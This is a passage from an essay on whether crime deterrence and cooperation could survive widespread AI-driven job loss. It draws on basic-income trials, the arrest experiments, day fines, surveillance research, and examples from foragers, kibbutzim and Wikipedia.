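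The casino brought jobs and public services as well as payments, so the payments may not have caused all the improvements. The tribe also gave young people their own share at 18 if they had finished high school, and at 21 otherwise. This gave them a reason to stay in school, so the payments weren't entirely free of economic leverage.

Growing up with the extra money seems to have affected voting more than receiving it as an adult did. BIEN's *How Basic Income Could Restore Voting Rights to Poor Americans* (2018) describes a later study of the same families, which found that the children grew up to vote more, while their parents voted about as often as before. The study linked the children's increased voting to their better schooling and social skills. A two-year trial with adults would miss effects like these, whether good or bad.

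Swedish lottery winners provide a better test of what happens when people have less to fear from losing a job. In 2017, Cesarini and colleagues compared players who won large prizes with similar players who won little or nothing. They found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for someone who won $100,000. Vivalt and colleagues say their own participants arguably responded more strongly, but they also cite a study of other lottery winners who cut back more than their participants did.

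In later work on four Swedish lotteries, Cesarini and colleagues found that winning money did not reduce the chance of a criminal conviction. The estimated effect was a small increase, well within the range of chance. Swedes with higher incomes commit fewer crimes, but the results ruled out a reduction even one fifth as large as that pattern would suggest. The prizes also had no clear effect on delinquency among the winners' children, although that estimate was less precise.

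These results suggest that the link between wealth and lawful behaviour in Sweden comes mostly from something other than money, such as upbringing or schooling. They also give no clear sign that people behave worse when losing a job would hurt them less financially. But most prizes were too small to retire on, and most winners still had colleagues and careers. Sweden also gives generous support to people who lose their jobs, so the winners may have had little to fear from dismissal even before they won.

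### What trials cannot show

The first limit is sample size. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. In Finland, a 5% change in the number of suspects would be about 1 percentage point, so the standard error would have to be about 0.37 points, but it was 0.83. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the trial would have needed about five times as many recipients, or roughly 10,000. To detect a 5% change in property crime, it would have needed more than 50,000. The Gainesville trial had 115, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

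Larger trials would still miss effects that take decades to appear. A Finn who knew that the money would stop in December 2018 had good reason to keep looking for work and avoid a criminal record. In the Kenyan villages, people made different plans when they expected payments to last. New trials aren't necessarily longer. The payments in OpenResearch's *RISE Research Project now underway* (2026) last only 16 months.

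The studies that avoid one problem usually have another. The table compares them on three features of shared abundance.

| Study | Enough to live on? | How long did it last? | Did the neighbours get it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | No, without other benefits | Two years | No |
| Dauphin | Barely | About three years | Everyone could claim; about a fifth did |
| Gainesville | No | One year | No |
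| Texas and Illinois | No | Three years | No |
| Germany | Just about | Three years | No |
| Kenya | Only for the most basic needs | Twelve years promised | Yes |
| Alaska | No | Since 1982 | Yes |
| Eastern Cherokee | No | Since 1996 | Other members of the tribe |
| Swedish lotteries | A few of the largest prizes | For as long as the winner saved it | No |

A payment to everyone can change prices, wages and customs, so it matters whether a recipient's neighbours are paid too. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2025), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, point out that universal payments may increase demand for workers, which a trial with scattered recipients can't detect. Changes in customs are harder to measure. A man who received the basic income in Helsinki, like a laid-off Norwegian, still lived among people who worked. If everyone he knew had lived on a basic income too,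 he might have found other things to be proud of, or he might have lost the motivation to do anything. Crime could fall because nobody needed to steal, or rise because more young men were bored and idle together.

Even a lifelong payment to a whole country wouldn't be enough to test the worry about AI, because people could still choose to work. A bored recipient could apply for a job, and a teenager could still train to be a nurse. The trials gave people income without removing any jobs, and people in the layoff studies lost one job but could look for another. Researchers would have to take away the jobs as well to learn how people behave when everyone has an income and hardly anyone can find work, and no ethics committee would allow that.

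## Would punishment still deter people who have no job to lose?

Police and courts would still be there in a world without jobs, but a conviction would cost most people less. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a gamble. In its simplest form, his model implies that an offence is worth committing when:

$G > p(L + E)$

Here $G$ is the gain from the offence, $p$ is the chance of conviction, $L$ is the offender's loss from the legal penalty and $E$ is the earnings they would later lose because of a criminal record.

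Suppose Denise, the bus driver whose cousin wants to keep stolen bicycles in her garage, would face a 5% chance of conviction if she agreed. Suppose also that she would pay $2,000 to avoid the legal penalty and that a criminal record would cost her $25,000 in future earnings. Her expected cost is 5% of $27,000, or $1,350, so she should refuse if her cousin offers $500. If self-driving buses replace her but her income stays the same, a conviction would cost her only the legal penalty. Her expected cost then drops to $100, and $500 looks like a good deal.

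To make up the difference with harsher sentences, the courts would have to raise the penalty to the equivalent of $27,000 for her, more than thirteen times what it was before. If the penalty stayed the same, the chance of conviction would have to rise to $1,350 ÷ $2,000, or 67.5%. American police solve only about one in seven reported property crimes, so the current chance of conviction is far lower than that.

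### What else a conviction costs

The example overstates the problem because it leaves out everything Denise would lose besides pay and the legal penalty. Her mother would be ashamed of her, and her neighbours might stop inviting her in. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid that. The expected cost is then $1,850 while she has the job and $600 afterwards, and raising the chance of conviction to 15.4% would bring it back to about $1,850.

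Liberty may also be worth more to people with money and free time. A month in jail takes more from someone who had planned to spend it walking in the hills than from someone who would have been broke and bored at home. If this raised the cost of the legal penalty to Denise from $2,000 to $8,000, the chance of conviction would need to be only 10.3%. But that assumes people enjoy their free time, and the listless villagers of Marienthal might not have valued another month of it highly.

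| What a conviction costs Denise once the job has gone | Expected cost at a 5% chance | Chance needed to match the cost when she had the job |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalty ($2,000) | $100 | 67.5% |
| Legal penalty and reputation ($12,000) | $600 | 15.4% |
| The same, but she values her liberty more ($18,000) | $900 | 10.3% |

Conscience works differently, because Denise would feel guilty whether or not anyone caught her. If she would need $20,000 to overcome her guilt, losing her job reduces the amount she would need to cooperate from $21,850 to $20,900, and her cousin's offer is still too low. So removing the threat of lost earnings should matter mainly for people who have few scruples about the offence. That fits the layoff studies, in which job loss led to fewer than ten extra known offenders per thousand men.

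General prosperity can also reduce the gain from crime. Someone with plenty of money has less use for another $500, so they are less tempted to steal, as well as less afraid of a fine. But prosperity doesn't reduce the satisfaction of punching someone or driving too fast, so the model gives more reason to worry about violence and recklessness than about theft. When Norwegian plants closed and the men who worked there kept most of their income, serious traffic offences rose but theft did not.

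### Arresting men with and without jobs

The best experimental evidence on whether punishment affects people without jobs differently comes from American police forces in the 1980s. A trial in Minneapolis found that arresting men for minor domestic assaults made them less likely to reoffend. By 1992 about fifteen states required officers to arrest in such cases, and the federal government had paid for repeat trials in other cities.

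*The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) describes the Milwaukee trial, which covered 1,200 cases between April 1987 and August 1988. Once officers had decided that a case qualified, they called the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope containing one of three instructions. The officers were to arrest the suspect and hold him as usual, for about eleven hours, arrest him and release him after about three, or only warn him. Prosecutors took up fewer than 5% of the arrests, so for nearly everyone arrested, the time in custody was the whole punishment.

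Arrest reduced repeat violence for about a month. Over the longer run it had no overall deterrent effect, and there were some signs that the short arrests increased violence. But the effect differed between suspects with and without jobs. The Milwaukee figures below count later incidents that police reported to a women's shelter. The Omaha figures, from Sherman and colleagues' reanalysis of a smaller trial in Nebraska, show the share of suspects with any new arrest or complaint.

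| Trial and job status | Not arrested | Arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, employed (reports a year per 100 suspects) | 60 | 50 if held, 48 if released quickly |
| Milwaukee, unemployed (reports a year per 100 suspects) | 52 | 75 if held, 84 if released quickly |
| Omaha, employed (share reoffending) | 28% | 19% |
| Omaha, unemployed (share reoffending) | 53% | 57% |

Among men whom the Milwaukee police only warned, the unemployed were reported slightly less often than the employed. Unemployment was linked to more violence only among men who were arrested. The share of unemployed suspects who reoffended within six months was nearly the same after a standard arrest (28%) as after a warning (26%), but those who reoffended did so more often after an arrest.

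The jobs were modest, and the most common included security guard, grocery cashier and car wash attendant. If employment did make the difference, the job didn't have to be a promising one. Employed men whom the police released after three hours did at least as well as those held for eleven. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the men released early may have been relieved to get out in time for work and unwilling to risk it again.

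The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Individuals* describes a similar split in a trial of 907 cases in the Miami area between 1987 and 1989. Repeat assaults were about as common whether or not the police made an arrest (9.0% and 10.6%), but arrest reduced them among employed suspects and increased them among unemployed ones. Marriage made no clear difference to the effect of arrest. In Milwaukee, arrest was associated with about 30% more reports among unmarried suspects and about 12% fewer among married ones. Once the researchers took account of jobs, schooling and race, that difference could easily have been chance.

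Rosbough (2013), in *When Do Legal Sanctions Produce Conformity?*, quotes two of the Milwaukee researchers, who suggest that arrest may make men with little to lose more violent because they have no reason to restrain their anger and may use violence to fend off the shame of being humbled. An employed man may be just as angry, but he has a job to lose.

### Does the split by employment hold up?

The Milwaukee experiment randomized arrest but not employment, and the unemployed suspects differed from the others in many ways. The results also varied by race and education. A standard arrest was followed by a third more reports among Black suspects, about half as many among white suspects, and more among men who hadn't finished high school. Having a job may have mattered in itself, or it may have been a sign of other advantages.

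*Published Findings from the Spouse Assault Replication Program* (Garner, Fagan and Maxwell, 1995) found that employment was the only suspect characteristic that consistently changed the effect of arrest across the four trials that examined it. But each trial's analysis measured a different outcome, such as any new crime in Omaha and any new assault in Miami. None of the analyses used the interviews with victims, who report far more violence than the police record. Among hundreds of possible comparisons, some would produce striking results by chance.

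*The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2002) is the largest analysis, pooling 4,032 cases from five cities, but it doesn't report whether arrest worked better on men with jobs. By the victims' accounts, arrest reduced the odds of any further abuse by 25% and the number of incidents by 30%. In police records the reductions were between 4% and 12%, and could have been due to chance. Employed suspects committed fewer repeat offences than unemployed ones, by 21% on the victims' accounts and 15% in police records. This was true whether or not the police arrested them, so it doesn't show that arrest deterred them more.

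Later writers have nonetheless said that the pooled analysis answered the question. Sherman and Harris (2014) say in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* that it covered all six trials and confirmed that arrest affects jobless and employed suspects differently. The analysis covered only five of the trials and contains no such result.

The pooled analysis gives an indirect reason to doubt that having a job mattered as much as the Milwaukee figures suggest. Only 47% of the Milwaukee suspects had jobs, compared with 87% in Colorado Springs, according to a National Institute of Justice summary of the research (2001). If arrest deterred men with jobs and provoked men without them, it should have worked much better in Colorado Springs, but the pooled analysis found no sign that its effect differed between cities. This doesn't rule out a difference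 between men with and without jobs, because cities differ in many other ways.

Other research is also mixed. Of the ten studies that Rosbough reviewed, some found that punishment worked better on people with more to lose, others found no difference, and one found the reverse. In that study, of about 3,100 domestic violence cases, jail or probation was associated with fewer new arrests among the poorest offenders and more among the best off. Judges chose who got those sentences, so the groups may not have been comparable. Jail could also have caused the better-off men to lose the jobs that had been restraining them.

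There is moderate evidence that arrest deters men with jobs, and weaker evidence that it backfires on men without them. If it does backfire, the warning applies mainly when AI has displaced only some workers, because the unemployed men in Milwaukee were mostly poor and lived in a city where others still had work. A displaced accountant with a comfortable income might react quite differently to arrest.

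Arrest may also harm the people it is meant to protect. Sherman and Harris traced the Milwaukee victims 23 years later and found that 9.3% of those whose partners had been arrested were dead, compared with 5.7% of those whose partners got a warning. Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and most were from illnesses such as heart disease. Nobody knows how a partner's arrest could have caused these deaths, and the true increase in the death rate could be as small as 2%. But the finding is a reason not to assume that more arrests are a harmless substitute for people having something to lose.

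### Fair treatment by the police

How the police make an arrest may matter as much as whether they make one. In *Do Fair Procedures Matter?*, Paternoster, Bachman and colleagues (1997) returned to the Milwaukee data and looked at what arrested men had said about their treatment, such as whether the officers had listened to both sides. Their estimates imply that men who felt most fairly treated later committed about 38% fewer assaults than men who felt least fairly treated. Those who felt most fairly treated committed no more assaults than men who had only been warned.

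Arrest itself seemed to work better on men with more to lose, but fair treatment made as much difference to men with little to lose as to anyone else. If that is right, fair treatment is one of the few deterrents that automation wouldn't weaken. People like to feel that the authorities regard them as full members of society, and someone without a job might care about that more than most.

But nobody randomly assigned the men to polite or rude officers. A man who stays calm is more likely to get a hearing, and perhaps less likely to hit his partner again. Paternoster and colleagues also had full answers from only 223 arrested men and estimated the missing answers statistically.

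A later experiment gives the idea some support. David Weisburd and colleagues randomly chose officers in three American cities for a week's training in treating people fairly, then sent them to patrol high-crime streets (*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, 2022). Recorded crime on those streets fell by 14% relative to streets patrolled by officers without the training, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Only 28 officers took part, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the result.

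### Why getting caught matters more than the sentence

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of conviction doubles the whole expected loss from an offence, including any lost earnings. Doubling only the legal penalty deters less if the offender has earnings to lose, and just as much if not. But in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught has a much more convincing effect on crime than the length of the sentence, particularly where sentences are already long.

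Longer sentences can have little deterrent effect, partly because their later years are far off and people who commit crimes tend not to look far ahead. Many also have little idea what the sentence would be. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young people in Florida, who face much harsher punishment from the day they turn 18. Their offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

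Another reason the certainty of getting caught deters people is that much of what they fear happens whatever the sentence, including the shame, having to tell their family and losing their job. Some of this deterrent effect may therefore depend on economic leverage, and the same chance of arrest might deter people less if they had no job to lose.

The police can also prevent crime without arresting anyone. Nagin compares officers in this role to sentinels. A thief who sees a constable outside the jeweller's walks on because the robbery would probably fail. In the formula, the constable raises the chance of conviction and also reduces the gain from the attempt, which gives even someone with nothing to lose a reason not to try.

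Hiring more police reduces crime, but not by enough to replace the deterrent effect of losing $25,000 in earnings. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated that a 10% larger police force reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), Chalfin and other colleagues found that American cities prevented about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they added. Larger forces also made more arrests for petty offences, disproportionately of Black residents. Even on the more generous assumptions about Denise, the chance of conviction would have to double, and no city is likely to achieve that by hiring more police.

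### Short, certain punishments

If certainty matters more than severity, authorities might do well to punish every breach immediately but lightly. A judge in Hawaii tried this with people on probation for drug offences and other crimes. They took frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed went straight to jail, usually for a few days. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial in which 21% of those in the judge's programme were arrested again within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

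The result wasn't repeated in other states. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested the same approach on about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas (*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2016). Those on the new programme were about as likely to be arrested again as those on ordinary probation. The judge in Hawaii may have been unusually persuasive, or ordinary probation may have been better in the other states than in Hawaii.

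A narrower scheme in South Dakota looks more promising. People whose offences involved alcohol had to take a breath test every morning and evening, and went straight to jail for a day or so if they failed. *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Beau Kilmer and colleagues, 2013) found that counties which adopted the scheme had 12% fewer repeat arrests for drink-driving and 9% fewer arrests for domestic violence. This wasn't a randomised trial. The scheme also punished a single act that frequent testing made almost impossible to get away with, and crimes such as burglary are much harder to detect.

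### Could cameras make up the difference?

AI might raise the chance of getting caught far more cheaply than hiring more police, since software can watch thousands of cameras at once. There is good evidence that identification technology can deter people who already have a record. In 2005 Denmark began adding many more suspects to its DNA database. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, found that being in the database reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42%. They estimated that each 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. People in the database also became more likely to find work or enrol in education, which may have helped keep them out of trouble, but that help would not be available in a world without jobs.

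Ordinary cameras have a smaller effect. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The reduction was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violence.

Facial recognition could make cameras more of a threat, because the police could identify the people on them. London's Metropolitan Police, in its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025), counted 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 from vans with cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The arrests show that the police can find people this way, but not that the vans deterred anyone, since many of those arrested were wanted for earlier offences. To measure deterrence, a force would need to send the vans to randomly chosen streets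 and then compare crime there with crime on the other streets.

The cameras scanned more than three million faces to produce those arrests, or over 3,000 per arrest. They wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. That error rate is very low, but the number of false alarms would grow with use. If each of London's nine million residents passed one such camera a day, the same rate would produce about 30 false alarms daily, or 11,000 a year.

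A false alarm does the most harm when officers trust it. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, often without basic steps such as checking an alibi. People without jobs wouldn't lose a job over such a mistake, but they could still spend a night in a cell and have to explain the arrest to their children.

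The greater harm to liberty would remain even if the software were more accurate. Street cameras can't record most domestic violence, or the bicycles in Denise's garage. To bring the chance of conviction near 67.5% for offences like these, the state would have to watch people at home and read their messages, and it would see everything else they did there. The same system can identify people at a demonstration. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology then helped to suppress further protest.

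Much of this surveillance might also be unnecessary. Reputation and conscience would still restrain most people after they lost their jobs, so a moderate rise in detection, aimed at serious offences in public places, could replace much of the lost deterrence. Watching everyone all the time would burden millions of people to deter a few.

### Fines when money matters less

Fines are the penalty that abundance could most obviously weaken. If utility is logarithmic, as many economists assume, a $200 fine hurts someone with $20,000 a month only about a tenth as much as someone with $2,000. If everyone became ten times richer and fines stayed the same, a parking fine would be a small price for the convenience of parking on the pavement.

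Governments can tie fines to income, as Finland does for more serious offences. A court there sets the number of "day fines" according to the offence, and the value of each depends on the offender's income. The basic formula takes monthly income after tax, subtracts €255 and divides by 60. Someone with €3,000 a month pays about €46 per day fine, and someone with €30,000 pays about €496. In 2023 a Finnish businessman, Anders Wiklöf, received a speeding fine of €121,000.

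Such fines seem to have some effect, but it wears off. Finnish drivers pay income-based fines when they exceed the limit by more than 20 km/h, so the penalty can jump by hundreds of euros for one extra kilometre an hour. Martti Kaila compared drivers on either side of that threshold in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* An extra €200 reduced reoffending by about 15% over the next six months, but the difference had vanished after a year. Drivers also didn't take care to stay just below the threshold, although Becker's model predicts they should, perhaps because few knew exactly where it was.

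The usefulness of income-based fines would depend on who owns the machines. If everyone lived on the same basic income, people would pay the same fine for the same offence, and a government could do just as well by raising ordinary fines in line with living standards. Income-based fines would matter more under concentrated abundance, where a flat fine large enough to deter most people would not deter the owners. But the very rich often hold their wealth in shares that grow in value without producing much taxable income, so a fair fine might have to account for wealth too.

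A fine can also weaken people's sense that they are doing wrong. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high even after the fine was dropped. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, until the fine let them see the extra time as a service they could buy. In a rich society with low fines, people could come to think of breaking other rules as something they can pay for.

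Larger fines would solve that problem, but someone who lives entirely on a basic income can pay a fine only out of that income, so the courts would have to take part of a payment that was supposed to be unconditional. A government could limit the damage by protecting enough for food and rent and requiring a hearing before any deduction. It could also sentence people to unpaid work instead of fining them. Picking up litter in a park, for example, would take the same number of hours from rich and poor people.

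## How do groups keep order without pay or dismissal?

Many groups get people to follow rules without paying them. Volunteer lifeboat crews obey their coxswain in a storm, and unpaid choir members turn up to rehearsals. Members follow the rules mostly because they expect to meet again, they hear how the others have behaved, and the group can exclude them.

### Why neighbours return favours

Suppose Denise, the bus driver, and her neighbour Carl can each do the other one favour a week, such as minding a child for an evening. The giver of a favour loses 2 units of satisfaction and the receiver gains 5. If both help, each gains 3. If Carl helps and Denise doesn't, she gains 5 and he loses 2. If they met only once, each would do better by not helping, whatever the other did, so neither would help and neither would gain anything.

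Since they expect to meet every week, Carl can keep helping until Denise lets him down, and then stop for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight Denise gives to next week's satisfaction compared with this week's, reduced by the chance that one of them will have moved away. If she always helps, she gets $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $3/(1-\delta)$. If she cheats, she gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. So helping pays when:

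$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge 0.4$

In general, $\delta$ has to be at least what the helper gives up divided by what the other person gains, here 2/5. A patient woman who is 90% sure that Carl will still live next door has a $\delta$ of about 0.9 and will help. If Carl were a holidaymaker with a 10% chance of coming back, she wouldn't help him.

Cooperation breaks down among strangers who can leave without losing anything. If Denise could cheat Carl and find a new partner every week who knew nothing about her, she would gain 5 a week instead of 3, and she wouldn't help however patient she was. Gossip can solve this. Suppose that after she cheats, a fraction $r$ of the people she meets have heard about it and refuse to help her. She then does at least as well by helping when $\delta r \ge 0.4$, so with a $\delta$ of 0.9, at least 44% of her future partners must know. A group can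 also make newcomers prove themselves before they get anything back. If Denise loses about 2.2 units each time she starts again somewhere else, she no longer gains by cheating and moving on.

Abundance could weaken this kind of cooperation even if people stayed as patient as before. If a machine could mind the child nearly as well, Carl's favour might be worth only 2.5 to Denise, and $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.8. If it were worth less than 2, the favours wouldn't be worth doing. People who need little from their neighbours don't lose much by being shut out, so a group in a rich, automated society would have to offer something that machines can't easily supply, such as friendship or a good reputation.

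### What happens when people can punish each other

Economists study larger groups with the "public goods game". Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

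Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of this game with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players could see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. Many players did so, although a purely selfish player would never punish in the last round, when it costs money and can't influence later behaviour. They punished the worst free riders hardest. In groups that stayed together, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two thirds of that round's earnings.

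Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended. In fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Punishment also worked, though less well, when the groups changed every round. These players almost never met the same people again, so the simple repeated game can't explain their cooperation. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders.

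In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston, players punished people who had given less than they had and hardly anyone else. In Muscat and Athens, they also spent a good deal on punishing people who had given as much as they had or more. The first two rows of the table come from Fehr and Gächter and the rest from Herrmann and colleagues.

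| Players | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Zurich, new group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment produced no clear gain. Revenge seems to be one reason, since players who had lost money in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. Some players may also have disliked people whose generosity made them look bad.

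Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. Data from sixteen groups of students can't prove what caused this. But informal punishment worked best where people already trusted formal punishment, which suggests that neighbours couldn't simply take over if courts and police became less effective.

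Punishment can make people contribute more to a group and still leave them worse off, because the punisher and the person punished both lose money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested 360 versions of the public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a shared fund, on 7,100 people (*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, 2025). Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%.

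### When the stakes are status or access

All these players were competing for money, which might matter less to people with plenty of it. In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), David Masclet and colleagues let some players express disapproval by assigning points that cost nobody anything. At first this raised contributions about as much as fines did, but the effect of fines lasted longer. Disapproval may matter more among people who know each other than among anonymous students, who can ignore it and leave.

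The threat of exclusion seems to work better. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma and colleagues let players vote to expel others, and contributions rose to nearly 100%. But expelled players also lost money, because they moved to a group with less to share. In the British miners' strike of 1984, which Fehr and Gächter cite, strike-breakers lost mainly company and standing. Mining communities expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel.

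Scholars disagree about whether people outside the laboratory punish strangers at their own expense. The philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but argues in *Reciprocity* (2010) that real groups mostly use methods that burden the punisher less, such as gossip and avoiding cheats. These methods depend on people continuing to meet, as Denise and Carl do.

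### Criticism and departure among foragers

Bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers have no police, no wages and nobody with the authority to give orders. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that people in these bands would like to dominate each other as much as people anywhere else, and stay equal only because they unite against anyone who starts to bully the others. The band first criticizes a man who acts superior. Criticism works partly because he knows that the band can go on to avoid him, expel him or, in rare cases, kill him.

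*Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) describes how the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia keep order. Wiessner took notes on 308 of their conversations, half in 1974, when they lived mainly by foraging, and half in 1996–97. More than half included criticism of someone, and only 7% included praise. About a fifth of the criticism took the form of jokes, mockery or mime. If that failed, people complained more harshly, often at night and loudly enough for the whole camp to hear. The person criticized could expect less help and meat until tempers cooled.

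In 1974 some Ju/'hoansi accused a respected leader, who owned cattle, of acting like a big shot and failing to share. He listened in silence, remarked some time later that one of his cows had become dangerous, slaughtered it and gave the meat away. Influential people attracted about twice as much criticism as average ones. Anyone could criticise the powerful to their faces, and in this respect the Ju/'hoansi did better than most employers.

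Wiessner estimated that criticism led people to change their behaviour, or at least consider doing so, in only about a quarter of cases. The Ju/'hoansi also put little effort into making people work. Every camp had able-bodied members who produced far less than others, but only 5 of the 171 conversations with criticism involved complaints about laziness. Lazy people were, however, held in low regard and had fewer chances to marry and fewer partners for exchanging gifts.

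People could also leave. One group of families fell out with their hosts over meat, moved 9 km away and soon got on well with them again. Leaving was easier for people who had relatives in other camps, and it calmed disputes that might have turned violent. Boehm reports that foraging bands are bad at controlling murder, which usually arises from rivalry between men over women. Someone without authority who tries to make peace may also be killed.

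By the 1990s the Ju/'hoansi were getting government food rations and pensions, and complaints about neglect of relatives had declined, perhaps because relatives were less needy or because people had come to expect less of each other. But they had settled in permanent villages and could buy alcohol in town, and criticism of drunkenness had increased. Over the following years homicide rose enormously, and offenders faced few consequences. Wiessner thinks the old methods wouldn't be enough in a larger society whose members move around less. The government has begun to support councils of traditional leaders to help keep order.

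### Equal pay in the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutz is a better test of whether people work without a financial reward. People who wanted a community without private property founded the first one in 1910 and most of the others by the 1940s. Members worked on the kibbutz's farm or in its factory, ate together in a dining hall, and received an equal share whatever they did. Census figures from 1961 to 1995 show that working members put in longer hours than other Israeli Jews, although economists would expect many of them to slack.

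People can work long hours without working hard. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that still shared everything equally rated their community's work ethic lower, but its social atmosphere higher, than members of less equal kibbutzim did. Pupils also got higher grades after their kibbutz moved away from equal sharing, presumably because they expected to gain more from their education.

Kibbutz members ate together regularly, so they could shame anyone who shirked. They also chose new members carefully, typically voting on applicants only after a trial of a year or two. Kibbutzim still tended to attract people who had earned less outside and to lose their most skilled members. More than a fifth of the adults who lived in a kibbutz in 1983 had left by 1995.

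Kibbutzim never lost their economic leverage over members, because anyone who left gave up their home and their share of everything the community owned, with only a modest sum to start again. The economist Ran Abramitzky found in *The Limits of Equality* that people were less likely to leave wealthier kibbutzim, which also stayed more equal. Life in many kibbutzim became less attractive in the late 1980s, after they had borrowed too much, and skilled workers could earn more elsewhere. By 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most of the others let members keep part of what they earned and used the rest to fund a safety net.

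Shared wealth therefore seems to have helped members cooperate, partly because they would lose it if they left. If everyone in the country had a comfortable income, a kibbutz couldn't keep people this way. It would have to rely on members' belief in the cause or enjoyment of each other's company, and belief tends to fade. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing, but each generation was less ideological than the last.

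### Blocking and banning on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are nearly all unpaid, and they can leave whenever they like. An editor who inserts nonsense into an article usually gets a polite note first, then firmer warnings. If those don't work, a volunteer administrator can block the account for a day or so, and for longer if the trouble resumes. Blocked editors can appeal, and a different administrator decides. Editors of the English-language version elect an arbitration committee to handle the most serious disputes about conduct. The committee can ban people from a subject or the whole site, and remove an administrator's powers.

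Wikipedia's software keeps nearly every edit on public record, so an accuser can usually point to exactly what someone did. The main weakness is that a banned editor can come back under a new name, just as Denise could escape her reputation by finding new partners. Wikipedia discourages this by barring new accounts from many sensitive articles. Some are open only to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits, so a returning troublemaker has to do a fair amount of useful or at least harmless work before causing trouble there.

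Recognition can also motivate people who aren't paid. For *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave "barnstars", small pictures that editors award each other as thanks, to randomly chosen editors from Wikipedia's most active 1%. The recipients became 60% more productive than similar editors who got nothing. These editors were already very committed, so a barnstar might do little for someone who doesn't care about Wikipedia.

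Editors also care about a fair hearing. In 2019 the foundation that runs Wikipedia's servers banned an administrator, Fram, from the English site for a year, without showing him or the editors the evidence. About 20 administrators gave up their powers in protest. The foundation let the elected committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban but decided not to restore Fram's administrator powers automatically. The foundation had the legal right to ban him, but it relied on thousands of volunteers who could refuse to run the site.

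Sometimes people break rules because they don't know them. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), J. Nathan Matias tested this on Reddit's science forum, which had about 13 million subscribers. In randomly chosen discussions, a notice at the top listed the rules and explained that moderators would remove comments that broke them. The notice raised the share of newcomers' comments that followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points, and on average 70% more newcomers took part. Perhaps they felt safer joining in once they knew moderators would deal with abuse. But the notice also reminded them of a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether they complied out of respect for the rules or to keep their comments from being removed.

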